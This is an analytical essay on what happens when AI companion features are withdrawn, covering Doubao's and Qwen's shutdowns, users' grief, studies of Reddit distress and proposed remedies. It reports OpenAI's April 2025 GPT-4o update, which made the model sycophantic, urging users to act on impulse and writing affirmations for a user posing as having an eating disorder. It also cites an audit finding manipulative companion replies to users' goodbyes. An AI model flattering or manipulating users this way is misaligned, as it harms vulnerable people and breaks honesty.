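Qwen's users could copy or export their conversations, but only before the feature closed. Doubao gave users three extra months of access to their records, but nobody could talk to a Doubao companion after 15 July.

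It is hard to establish whether the law forced the companies to act, though the dates suggest it did. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments" and did not mention the Measures. Yang (2026), in *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能*, reports that the authorities had already briefed platforms on checking minors' ages and preventing emotional manipulation, and that the shared date was no coincidence. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects.

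ByteDance kept offering humanlike characters, which is the best evidence that the law left the companies a choice. Lü (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能* for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that people could still create such characters in Maoxiang and in Coze, ByteDance's tool for building agents. Some users objected to a blanket removal and suggested that the companies check identities to keep minors out, or charge for the feature.

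The companies had some reason to be cautious, however. The Measures provide for supervision that varies with the type and risk of a service, but the authorities had not published detailed standards when the companies announced the closures. People in the industry told Lü that a general assistant with a huge, disorderly collection of user-made characters could not meet the requirements for reviewing them all. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for defining terms poorly and leaving it unclear which companies have which duties.

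The fines are small for companies of this size, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone's life or health has been harmed. But the authorities can also suspend new account registrations, which would be a much bigger threat to an app as popular as Doubao. Moving companions to a dedicated app was a reasonable way to reduce that risk, because ByteDance could add age checks and reminders there without changing its main product.

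None of this explains why users got so little warning. The government published the final Measures 96 days before they took effect, but ByteDance did not tell Doubao's users until 12 days before. It may have been waiting for the detailed standards, but it could have warned users in April or May that the feature was at risk. Lü also found that by 4 July the closure notice was no longer on the relevant pages of either app, so some users may have missed it.

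Luka had done something similar three years earlier, when it removed erotic roleplay for everyone after an Italian order about Italians' data. In both cases a regulator acted partly to protect children, and a company responded with a change that also took something from adults.

### The move to Maoxiang

Doubao's users had to rebuild their companions by hand on Maoxiang, as Soulmate's users had done on other apps. The notice said only that people could create new agents there, and the technology site ifanr's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) confirms that ByteDance provided no way to transfer an existing character with its memory. Some reports describe users as having three months to "migrate" their characters, which makes the process sound easier than it was.

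Those who tried found that the voice, the way of reasoning and the memory were all different. Ifanr attributes the differences to the change of model, as with Soulmate's clones, and also to different safety rules and software for selecting which old conversations to retrieve.

ByteDance owned both Doubao and Maoxiang, so it was better placed to help users move than Soulmate's developers, whose users had to go to competitors. Article 16 bars a provider from passing conversations to a third party unless the user clearly agrees. Even if Maoxiang counted as a third party, ByteDance could have asked users for consent. A transfer might not have satisfied them, since Maoxiang works differently, but it would have spared them from copying two years of conversation by screenshot.

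### How users responded

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and said she never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said (*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). A woman in Tianjin published a memorial to her "AI husband", writing that he was not real but that "a string of code" had given her the greatest emotional support (*China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like*, 2026).

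Others did get a last day. A postgraduate from Kunming, also surnamed Li, spent it going over shared memories with Scaramouche, a companion based on a character in the game *Genshin Impact*. She had once talked to him for more than five hours a day and credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that she told him she would find him again. After the closure, she looked for traces of him in one new agent after another and was disappointed each time. Promising to find him again may have made it harder for her to accept the loss.

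The Associated Press reports that users protested by uninstalling the apps, uploading their chat histories to other services, and urging one another to call the authorities and the companies. It also reports many complaints, judging by posts and screenshots on social media. On 1 August, users posted their objections together on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app.

One of them, a woman surnamed Tang, used Doubao to develop stories about characters she had invented, pacing around her room as she talked to them. Like the people who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, she lost a creative aid rather than a companion in the usual sense. She had heard about the new rules in May but assumed that Doubao's agents would be spared. She tried Maoxiang but gave up because it had advertisements and its characters slipped out of their roles too easily.

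Another user's account shows that a companion can do harm both while it is available and when it is withdrawn. Chen built an agent from her ex-boyfriend's personality, habits and recorded voice so that she could tell it things she could no longer say to him. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She told Sixth Tone that this became an addiction and made her cling to the past, and that she came to value the agent above her real memories. She still felt a wave of grief when the feature closed. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on a third platform, and she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

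### How many people lost a companion

Fortune ran an Associated Press story under a headline about millions of bereft users, but the story gives no count of them. The available figures cover all of Doubao's users and agents, not just the people who lost companions. In May 2024, Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million agents, according to Sixth Tone. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but no newer count of agents has appeared.

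Some users made several agents, and many agents were tutors, tools or experiments that their makers soon forgot, so the number of agents is not a count of people who lost a companion. If one in a hundred of the agents that existed in May 2024 was a companion somebody loved, there were 80,000 such characters, though the true share could easily be several times higher or lower. Not everyone who tried the feature would have mourned its loss, let alone all 382 million users. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that she was not too attached to AI services, although one had helped her when she started her first job in the city and knew nobody her own age.

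### The reasons for the rules

The regulator says it wants humanlike AI to develop in a healthy way. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence and data security among the risks that have become more prominent. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that China often regulates to pre-empt problems, and pointed to suicides among young Americans who had used AI companions. The law professor Angela Zhang also thought those cases gave the government a strong incentive to act, but doubted that the rules would hold the industry back much.

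A 2026 study of 1,131 Character.AI users, described by Ifanr, supports the concern about dependence. Of those users, 237 donated more than 460,000 messages. People who used chatbots heavily for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, especially if they had few social contacts offline. Unhappy people may have turned to chatbots more, but either way the finding suggests that those who relied most on a companion would have the fewest people to turn to if it closed.

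Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone he fears that a partner who always says what the user wants to hear will leave people lonelier. He expects regulation, as happened with video games, rather than a complete ban. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University whom Sixth Tone also interviewed, would also prefer better regulation, but emphasises that society does not recognise users' grief over losing AI companions. She wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

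Many users suspect another motive. Song repeated a common belief that the government wants women to give up their AI boyfriends and have more children because China's population is falling. Nobody has produced evidence for this. The Measures don't mention births, and the government could have extended its ban on virtual partners from minors to adults if it wanted to end their relationships with chatbots. But the suspicion is understandable, since the rules refer to protecting real relationships and the state openly encourages people to have children.

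### After 15 October

Doubao's notice said that after 15 October it would handle agents' data under its privacy policy, and users would no longer be able to view or recover the data in the app. Several news reports called this permanent deletion, which goes slightly further than the notice did. As the deadline approached, Ifanr reminded readers of it in an article prompted partly by Character.AI's filing for bankruptcy protection that week. News coverage of what followed is hard to find, so it is unclear how many people saved their records in time or asked ByteDance for more records.

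Data on the users is just as scarce. In *The Grief Nobody Counted* (September 2026), Tim Green complained that nobody was measuring what the closures had done. Sixth Tone and ifanr discuss research on AI companions, but neither cites a survey or clinical study of the people who lost theirs in July. Researchers could still recruit users who kept their chat logs, as the Character.AI study did, and ask how they have been since.

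## What differs between harmful and less harmful withdrawals

A study of one withdrawal can show that some users grieved, but not whether a different approach would have prevented their grief. Researchers need to compare many withdrawals to find that out. Do and colleagues made the first such statistical comparison. They compiled 30 changes to AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and measured how Reddit users reacted to 19 of the changes.

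They began with 79 chat apps that had at least a million downloads on Google Play, and searched the news for each app's name alongside words such as "shut down" and "restrict". They searched separately for apps that had closed and left the store. Of the 19 platforms, 16 were dedicated companions and three were general assistants: ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi. The list includes only one robot, Moxie, and does not cover online worlds.

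| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | Soulmate closed |
| Users could chat less, or keep less of their history | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of conversation |
| The companion could discuss or do less | 5 | ChatGPT sent emotional conversations to other models |
| A new model ran the same companion | 4 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 made characters seem repetitive |
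| One feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic roleplay |
| Users lost one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working |

Companies made 15 of these changes for safety or compliance, 11 for commercial or organisational reasons and five in the course of product development, with one event counted twice. The safety category also includes copyright claims that led Character.AI to delete characters. Commercial pressure led only to closures and to limits on how much people could chat or keep. Do and colleagues left the reasons out of their statistical model, so they cannot say whether users take a change better when it is meant to protect someone.

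### Four risk factors

Do and colleagues rated every event as high or low on four risk factors. They chose factors that a company could assess before making a change, and ignored users' reactions, which they wanted to explain.

Relational discontinuity is the removal or severe restriction of something users relied on to keep the relationship going. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, users could still talk to the same model, so the researchers rated this factor low. They rated it high when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o, even though ChatGPT kept running. They rated it high for 22 events in total, including all five that only limited what a companion could discuss or do.

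Population vulnerability is high if a change directly affects a group known beforehand to be at risk, such as the children who used Moxie. Nine events qualified. Changes to apps that attracted many lonely adults did not, because nobody could establish beforehand that everyone affected was at risk.

A communication deficit means that users got too little official information beforehand about what would change and when. Replika's removal of roleplay had this problem, as did 19 other events. Soulmate gave a week's notice, which was enough for a good rating.

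The last factor is a lack of transition support. Support here means concrete help, such as data export, temporary access to the old version, migration, refunds or a farewell, and an apology doesn't count. Companies gave no support in 22 of the 30 events. Soulmate offered none, while Inflection let Pi's users export their conversations.

Two researchers rated each event separately and their ratings agreed well, but a yes-or-no rating does not capture large differences between events. Moxie's shutdown counts as adequately announced, although Embodied told owners to expect it within days and could not give a date. It also counts as having transition support because of OpenMoxie, which was little use to parents who had never used a command line.

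### How the model works

Do and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which projects a forum's earlier trend past the event and treats any gap as the effect. For each day, they calculated the share of posts and comments that their software flagged as anxious, stressed, depressed, lonely or suicidal. For a single event, the core equation is

*y* = *p* + *a* + *bt* + *c* · *x* + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*)

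where *y* is the expected log-odds of a flag on day *t*, or ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) if the flagged share is *q*. The usual level has two parts, *p* for the platform and *a* for the particular event. The earlier trend is *b*, while *x* is the same measure in the three comparison forums and *c* is its weight. *D* switches from 0 to 1 at the event, when the log-odds jump by *θ* and their daily trend changes by *ψ*.

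The researchers fitted all 19 events together. If a small forum has only a few erratic posts, its estimate moves towards those for similar events, so one strange day matters less. They also let the jump depend on the risk factors:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *γ*₁*s*₁ + *γ*₂*s*₂ + *γ*₃*s*₃ + *γ*₄*s*₄ + *e*

Each *s* is an event's high or low rating on one factor, minus the average rating across events. Each *γ* is the difference that factor makes to the jump when the other three stay the same. *θ*₀ is the jump for an event with average ratings on all four factors, and *e* is the part of the jump specific to that event. The equation for *ψ* has the same form.

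### Which changes were followed by more distress

The table gives the immediate changes in odds. The last two columns compare events that rated high on a factor with events that rated low. A dash means the researchers found no reliable difference.

| Language in posts | Average event | High relational discontinuity | No transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Anxious | +10.1% | – | – |
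| Stressed | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Lonely | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depressed | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

Language expressing loneliness and depression did not reliably increase after an average event, but it increased more when users lost something central to the relationship or got no help. The technical size of a change therefore seems a poor guide to its effect, since a company can remove what people used an app for and still leave it running.

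Do and colleagues also scored the words people use about grief for emotional intensity and pleasantness. After changes with high relational discontinuity, this language was more intense but more pleasant. The pleasant words may express affection for the companion being lost rather than contentment, and players may have written in the same way in the last days of the ArcheAge test. The language was less pleasant when users had no transition support.

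Some of these differences were short-lived. Events without transition support began with 49% higher odds of lonely language, but the odds then fell by an extra 3.8% a day, which would close the gap in about ten days. The extra depressed language after high relational discontinuity would disappear in about a week. The researchers found no similar decline in suicidal language.

Poor communication made no detectable difference on the first day, but the odds of depressed language then rose by an extra 1.4% a day, which would add up to about 20% over two weeks. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence for giving notice. People warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than those cut off suddenly, and the warning helped strongly attached people most.

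### What 11.5% more suicidal language means

An 11.5% rise in odds can sound larger than it is. Do and colleagues do not report the usual share of posts that their software flags as suicidal, so suppose it is 2%. The odds are then 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Raising them by 11.5% gives 0.0228, and converting back gives

0.0228 / 1.0228 ≈ 2.2%

The software would flag about 22 posts in a thousand where it had flagged 20. The difference linked to relational discontinuity is larger. If the software flagged 20 posts in a thousand after a change that rated low on this measure, it would flag about 29 after an otherwise similar change that rated high.

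Neither figure is a rate of suicidal people, because the model counts posts and comments, and someone who writes ten can be counted ten times. The software may also misclassify talk of a lost companion as suicidal thoughts. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites earlier work showing that software trained on mental-health forums often relies on obvious words such as "depressed". In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) found that software trained on three common online signs of mental illness did well on data like its training data but poorly on actual patients.

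An accuracy of 90% is also less impressive when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose that 1% of posts express suicidal thoughts and that the software classifies 90% of suicidal and ordinary posts alike correctly. Among 1,000 posts, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 99. If the number of suicidal posts then doubled, the total flagged would rise by only 7%, from 108 to 116. If instead only the false alarms rose, from 10% to 11% of ordinary posts, the total would rise by 9%. The real increase could therefore be larger than the measured one, or there may have been no real increase.

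The results themselves suggest that changes in what people post about affect the measure. If the 19 events had the same mix of ratings as the full 30, the model would imply that suicidal language rose by about 23% after changes with high relational discontinuity and fell by about 15% after the rest. The fall probably occurs because changes such as a repetitive new model or a lost iPhone app fill a forum with technical complaints, which make distressed posts a smaller share of the total. Such changes are unlikely to make people less suicidal.

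### How firm the comparison is

For suicidal language after an average event, the 95% interval runs from a 1% fall in odds to a 25% rise, so it includes the possibility of no change. The same is true of 15 of the 22 effects that Do and colleagues report. They chose these effects by how probable their direction was under the model, keeping as many as they could while expecting no more than 5% to be in the wrong direction. That is a reasonable way to sort through 70 estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular effect is large enough to matter.

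The firmer results, whose intervals exclude zero, are the average rises in anxiety and stress, the extra suicidal and lonely language after high relational discontinuity, and the extra lonely language without transition support. Even these are imprecise. For example, the 45.6% difference in suicidal language could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 91%.

Nineteen events are also very few for separating the effects of four risk factors. Companies that offer transition support probably differ from the rest in other ways too, and may have more money or better relations with their users. Poor support may therefore partly be a sign of a badly run company, and adding an export button would not fix the company's other problems.

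The events were selected because they drew backlash, which probably inflates the average effect. This selection could also make the gap between closures and routine updates look smaller than it is, because the selected changes with low relational discontinuity are probably worse than ordinary updates.

Another problem is that the model allows only one date for each event. Character.AI's teenage users learned of their ban 27 days before the final cut-off. If the researchers date such an event from the cut-off, distress at the announcement counts as part of the "normal" period and the event looks milder. The data also end after 14 days, so they don't show whether a difference that seems to fade returns later, or how long a persistent one lasts.

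Do and colleagues found no reliable effect of population vulnerability on any measure, but only nine of the 30 events involved populations rated highly vulnerable, and young children rarely post on Reddit. They still advise extra care with vulnerable groups.

Users might not have been better off if the companion had stayed as it was. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used similar software to follow 3,451 Replika users on Reddit for a year before and after their first post in a Replika forum. These users later used more language expressing loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparable people who had not posted there. If using a companion caused this difference, losing it could raise distress for a fortnight but lower it over the following year.

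That conclusion would be premature. Yuan and colleagues could match users only on what their Reddit accounts showed, and people may start using a companion because their lives are getting worse. Some of the Replika users may also have joined the forum to complain about the February 2023 change, in which case part of the apparent effect of using Replika is an effect of withdrawal.

### Why users react differently to the same change

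Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted to know why the same update devastates one user and only annoys another. They read about 800 Reddit posts closely, stopping after two rounds in a row produced no new kinds of reaction. Unlike Do and colleagues, they included endings that users had chosen. The selection leans heavily towards Character.AI, whose forum supplied about 84% of the posts that a language model picked out for them.

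Researchers found that users' reactions depended partly on what they thought had caused the change in their companion. Those who blamed the company often believed that their companion was intact but trapped, and looked for ways to free it. One wrote that an upgrade had "possessed her so she could not even speak to me as her anymore." Users who thought the companion itself had changed, or had decided to leave, rarely discussed a fix, and some respected what they took to be its choice.

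A small minority thought of the companion and the model as the same thing, so they saw a new model as a new being. Lai found this view much more consistently in the protest over GPT-4o. Lai calls such relationships "platform-bound" and argues that users experience a change of model as both a bereavement and an injustice.

How final the loss seemed also mattered, because users who hoped to reverse it kept trying to repair the companion. Users who spoke of a companion's "death" did not always consider it permanent. Some meant that the companion was gone for good, but another had partly "reincarnated" theirs on Gemini, Google's chatbot.

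Users who named the companion, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or relative tended to write about heartbreak. Those who treated it more like a tool complained about poor service and rarely described the loss as permanent, presumably because a tool is easier to replace.

Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed more able to move on, although some found leaving painful. One credited a companion with helping them realise they were transgender and giving them the confidence to come out. They then left the companion because they didn't want to waste their new life "hiding in a digital space".

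These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for the role of finality is inconsistent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues link permanent loss to reflection and acceptance in their text, but their summary table also lists repeated attempts to fix things as the usual response to permanent loss. It lists the same response even for users who ended the relationship themselves. The table may be wrong, but as published it does not support the contrast in the text.

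The evidence is also somewhat circular, because users who ask a forum how to restore a companion will always seem to believe that the loss is reversible. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that the purpose of a post affects what they can infer from it. They also saw only snapshots, so someone who asked for a fix in the first week and wrote a farewell in the eighth would look like two kinds of user rather than one person who had gradually accepted the loss.

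The researchers judged both humanlike framing and grief from the wording of the same posts. Seeing a companion as a person may make its loss more painful, but grief may also make users more likely to call the companion "she" than "it".

### Comparing the cases

The two studies suggest comparing cases by what users lost, how much notice and help they had, and whether the loss seemed final. The entries on finality are rough judgements based on what companies announced and what users hoped for.

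| Case | What users lost | Notice | Help available | Seemed final? | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of Heroes, 2012 | Place and characters | Three months | Fans' own servers | Disputed | Petition and protest |
| ArcheAge test, 2012 | Characters a few weeks old | Known in advance | Game was returning | Yes | More contact between players |
| Aibo, from 2014 | Official repairs | Gradual loss | Independent repairers | Not while parts lasted | Repairs and funerals |
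| Jibo, 2019 | Conversation | Vague warning | Farewell speech | Partly | Public sadness |
| Moxie, 2024–25 | Conversation | Seven weeks, announced as days | OpenMoxie, letter for children | Unclear | Crying children on video |
| Replika, 2023 | Roleplay and warmth | None | Old version back after seven weeks | No | More distressed posts |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Whole companion | About a week | None | Yes, on that app | Grief in a survey of 58 |
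| Dot, 2025 | Whole companion | A month | Data export | Yes | Not studied |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Model | None | Back within days for subscribers | No | Grief and protest |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Model | 15 days | Adjustable newer models | Disputed | Larger protest |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | 27 days | Chat downloads, daily limits, support services | Yes | Distress and relief |
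| Doubao, 2026 | Custom characters | 12 days | Three months to save chats | Yes | Grief and complaints |

The last column can't be used to rank these cases by harm, because it records whatever somebody happened to look for. Dot, for example, looks harmless only because nobody studied its users. The evidence also differs in kind, and a petition, a survey answer and a crying child can't be compared on a single scale.

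What people lost explains some of the differences in harm better than whether a product closed. Players of City of Heroes and Uru lost their worlds but could still find one another, and they used those friendships to rebuild. Soulmate's users could also console each other, but each had lost a different companion. Star Wars Galaxies stayed open after its 2005 redesign, yet many players left because they could no longer live the lives they had made there. This fits Do and colleagues' finding about relational discontinuity, although they did not study games.

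Users protested even when they had weeks or months of notice. Notice gives people time to say goodbye, save their records or, as in ArcheAge, contact one another, but it can't replace what they relied on.

Companies also differed in whether people could use the help they offered. OpenMoxie could restore conversation, but only for families who managed to install it in time. Doubao's users could read old chats for three months but could not get a reply. Both companies would count as offering transition support under a yes-or-no rating, although a child who wants to talk to a robot needs something different from an adult who wants to keep a record.

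The cases also make it less clear that people would cope better if they accepted a loss as final. Luka and OpenAI both reversed a removal, so users who held out hope, like Uru's players before them, were not simply in denial. But each reversal makes it harder for users to believe the next removal announcement.

It is impossible to tell how much each feature contributed, because there are only 12 cases and they differ in product, country and year as well as in the features listed here. Doubao and Qwen allow a fairer comparison. Both removed companions in the same month and under the same rules, but only Doubao left old conversations readable. A survey of both products' users could have shown whether keeping those records helped, but nobody appears to have done one.

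## How to change or retire a widely used AI model

The provider of a widely used assistant can try a change on a small share of its users before releasing it to everyone. Such a trial could measure the change's effect on users, which nobody measured when Doubao and Qwen removed their companions. OpenAI ran a trial in April 2025, but it tracked whether people liked the new version. The update passed, and it made GPT-4o flatter its users.

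### The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model in ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then have it answer many prompts and score the answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. They use these scores to train the model to give answers like the high-scoring ones more often.

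The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked good alone, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

The update reached everyone on 25 April. The model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote some, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about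 24 hours.

None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to announce subtle changes as well as big ones. It had not announced this update because it expected few people to notice. This is OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing one. It shows that users' approval in the first few days is a poor guide to whether a change is good for them, and the same reasoning applies to a burst of complaints.

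### Routing sensitive messages to other models

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI's tests suggested that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

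Testing began later that month, and users noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to their "strong reactions" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the system switched models one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

According to Do and colleagues, some users complained that the routing interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred for emotional ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who complained of "the bot slipping my ai partners out of character", but say only that safeguards may have caused such lapses.

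OpenAI had published its plan more than three weeks before Turley's statement, yet Do and colleagues rated the change as inadequately announced. That seems fair, because the plan gave no date and most people don't read company blogs. Users had to notice that a reply sounded wrong and then ask which model had written it. With a visible label on each rerouted reply, they would have known straight away.

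Some evidence suggests that routing made replies safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, depending on the subject. OpenAI designed the comparison, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The result supports switching models when someone is in acute distress, but is a weaker reason to switch whenever a conversation turns emotional.

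A safety measure can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot that abruptly stops a conversation may add to the distress of an already vulnerable user. They propose this harm in a viewpoint paper and do not measure it. Still, a provider could, with little effort, have a safer model acknowledge the switch and continue the conversation.

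### How good the evidence is for each remedy

In the table below, "moderate" means an experiment on something close to the loss of a companion supports the remedy. "Weak" means the support comes from users' accounts, comparisons between unlike cases or experiments on less similar situations. No remedy is rated "strong", because nobody appears to have tested one experimentally in a real withdrawal and followed users for months.

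| Remedy | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Experiment with 26 people | Moderate |
| Temporary access to the old model | Experiment on an imagined update | Moderate |
| Export and migration | Users' accounts and a comparison of events | Weak |
| A farewell | Users' accounts and an experiment with a robot arm | Weak |
| Mental-health support | No test in a withdrawal | Untested |

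The evidence for giving users notice comes from *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 26 people interacted with an immersive AI companion. Some were warned before the interaction ended, and the others were cut off suddenly. The researchers compared the two groups' sense of loss using an analysis of covariance, which adjusts for another measured difference between participants.

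People who had been warned felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. If warnings had no effect, a difference at least this big would arise by chance in about one in 90 such experiments (*p* = 0.011). The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after the adjustment (partial *η*² = 0.252). The researchers found no short-term commercial cost to warning people.

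The warning reduced loss by 1.55 standard deviations among people with a strong parasocial bond to the companion and by 0.81 among the rest. Kim and colleagues conclude that the most attached people benefit most, but the study was probably too small to show this. If the 26 people were split evenly among the four subgroups, each had only six or seven members, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be about ±1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the difference itself.

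The main result is more reliable, but small experiments that find an effect often overestimate its size. The participants also had far less history with their companion than someone who has confided in one for two years. The experiment supports giving notice but can't show whether a month's notice is better than a week's.

The evidence for export and migration is weaker. Do and colleagues linked a lack of transition support to lonelier language, but the increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%. They also counted other kinds of help as transition support, so their result can't show whether exports made the difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that keeping mementos of a companion can honour the relationship but may also feed dependence if the user keeps dwelling on them. Still, an export is easy to provide and lets the user decide whether to keep such mementos.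 It would be most useful if it included the character description and saved memories as well as the conversations, in a format that other software can read.

A farewell needs testing before users see it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports an audit of leading companion apps in which over a third of replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative. Some pressed the user to respond, and others suggested the user was leaving too soon. In experiments, such replies kept people talking, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The research looked at everyday goodbyes, but a model that has learned to respond this way could do the same on its last day.

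Knox and colleagues suggest that giving an AI companion a happy departure might reduce users' distress, though they have not tested this. They recall that children were upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left. An ending like this would suit an invented character better than a general assistant, because most users of an assistant would find a staged goodbye bizarre.

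The case for offering mental-health support rests mostly on common sense. Some users will be in crisis when a provider withdraws a model, whether or not the withdrawal is the cause, and a link to a helpline is easy to add. Character.AI arranged such support for its teenage users, but no results have appeared. A link may also do little for someone who has just lost the chatbot they would have talked to, so contact with a person is probably better. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need help. OpenAI did not design it for retirements, but a provider could remind users of such a feature before retiring a model.

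### Whether the option to go back keeps people stuck

Believing that an old companion can return seems to help users in one study and harm them in another. In the experiment on an imagined update, users of AI companions expected to mourn less if they could restore a companion that had turned cold. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One called the cycle an addiction but kept going.

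These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the people involved had different reasons for hope. People in the experiment read that the company would let them go back to the old companion if they wanted to. The user who described an addiction was feeding saved conversations into a changed model and watching the companion fail again. Being able to go back removes much of the loss, but users with only a vague hope of it keep looking for a workaround.

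This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it. It also raises a doubt about temporary access, which gives people the old companion back and then takes it away again, whereas the option in the experiment had no end date. A few extra weeks might let people get used to the new model or only postpone their grief. OpenAI's temporary restoration of GPT-4o doesn't show which, because users learned the end date only 15 days ahead.

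The sensible compromise is to offer the old version until a firm end date, announced with the offer. The provider should keep to that date despite protests. It should make the option easy to find for people who miss the old version, but not promote it to everyone, because the offer slightly increased expected mourning among people whose companion had not changed.

To test whether temporary access to the old model reduces users' grief or only delays it, a provider could randomly give users no access, four weeks' access or open-ended access. It would need to measure their grief in the first week and again several months later. If temporary access only delays grief, the four-week group would grieve less than the no-access group at first, but no less by the end.

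### A worked example

Suppose a provider as big as OpenAI wants its assistant to be warmer in everyday conversation but to discourage emotional reliance. The new version would be friendly to a lonely user and encourage them to see other people, but it would no longer play a devoted partner.

The provider first needs to know roughly how many people this could upset. The latest share OpenAI appears to have published, in October 2025, is that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and put the figure at 1.2 billion in its DevDay 2026 recap that September. A simple estimate is

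*N* = *U* × *s* × *P* / *R*

where *U* is the number of weekly users and *s* is the share the software flags. *P* is the proportion of flagged users who really are attached, and *R* is the proportion of attached users whom the software catches. If the two kinds of error cancel out, *P* / *R* is 1 and the estimate is 1.8 million people.

OpenAI warns that its software produces false positives and that small differences in method can change such figures a lot. If half of the flags were wrong and the software caught 80% of attached users, there would be about 1.1 million attached users. If 90% of the flags were right but the software caught only 30% of attached users, there would be 5.4 million. These figures show that a tiny percentage of users can be a very large number of people, but they don't forecast how many would grieve, since an attached user might like the new version.

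#### The four risk factors

Relational discontinuity, the loss of something users relied on to keep the relationship going, is high because refusing to play a partner takes away something users could do before. A warmer tone alone would count as low under Do and colleagues' rules. These rules count lost abilities but not changes of character, so a companion that turned cold but still did everything it used to do could be rated low. The imagined-update experiment suggests that people would mourn such a companion, so a provider should also treat a marked change of personality as high risk.

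Population vulnerability is also high, because this update aims to change how the assistant treats people who rely on it emotionally, and the provider's software identifies many of them before the update. An ordinary update to a general assistant would rate low.

The provider controls the other two factors, communication and transition support. It can tell users what will change and when, let them export their data, and keep the old version available for a time.

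#### Notice and rollout

No experiment shows how much notice is best. Thirty days is reasonable because it gives users time to save conversations and try the new version, and it is close to what Dot and Character.AI gave. The company should post the notice inside the app and explain plainly what the assistant will stop doing. Everyone should receive it, because a message sent only to flagged users would reveal that the company had classified them as emotionally dependent.

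The provider should then release the new version to randomly chosen accounts in stages, and keep an equally large random group on the old one for comparison. It has to identify attached users from conversations they had before the change. The new assistant discourages people from expressing attachment, so later conversations would show less of it even if nobody felt differently.

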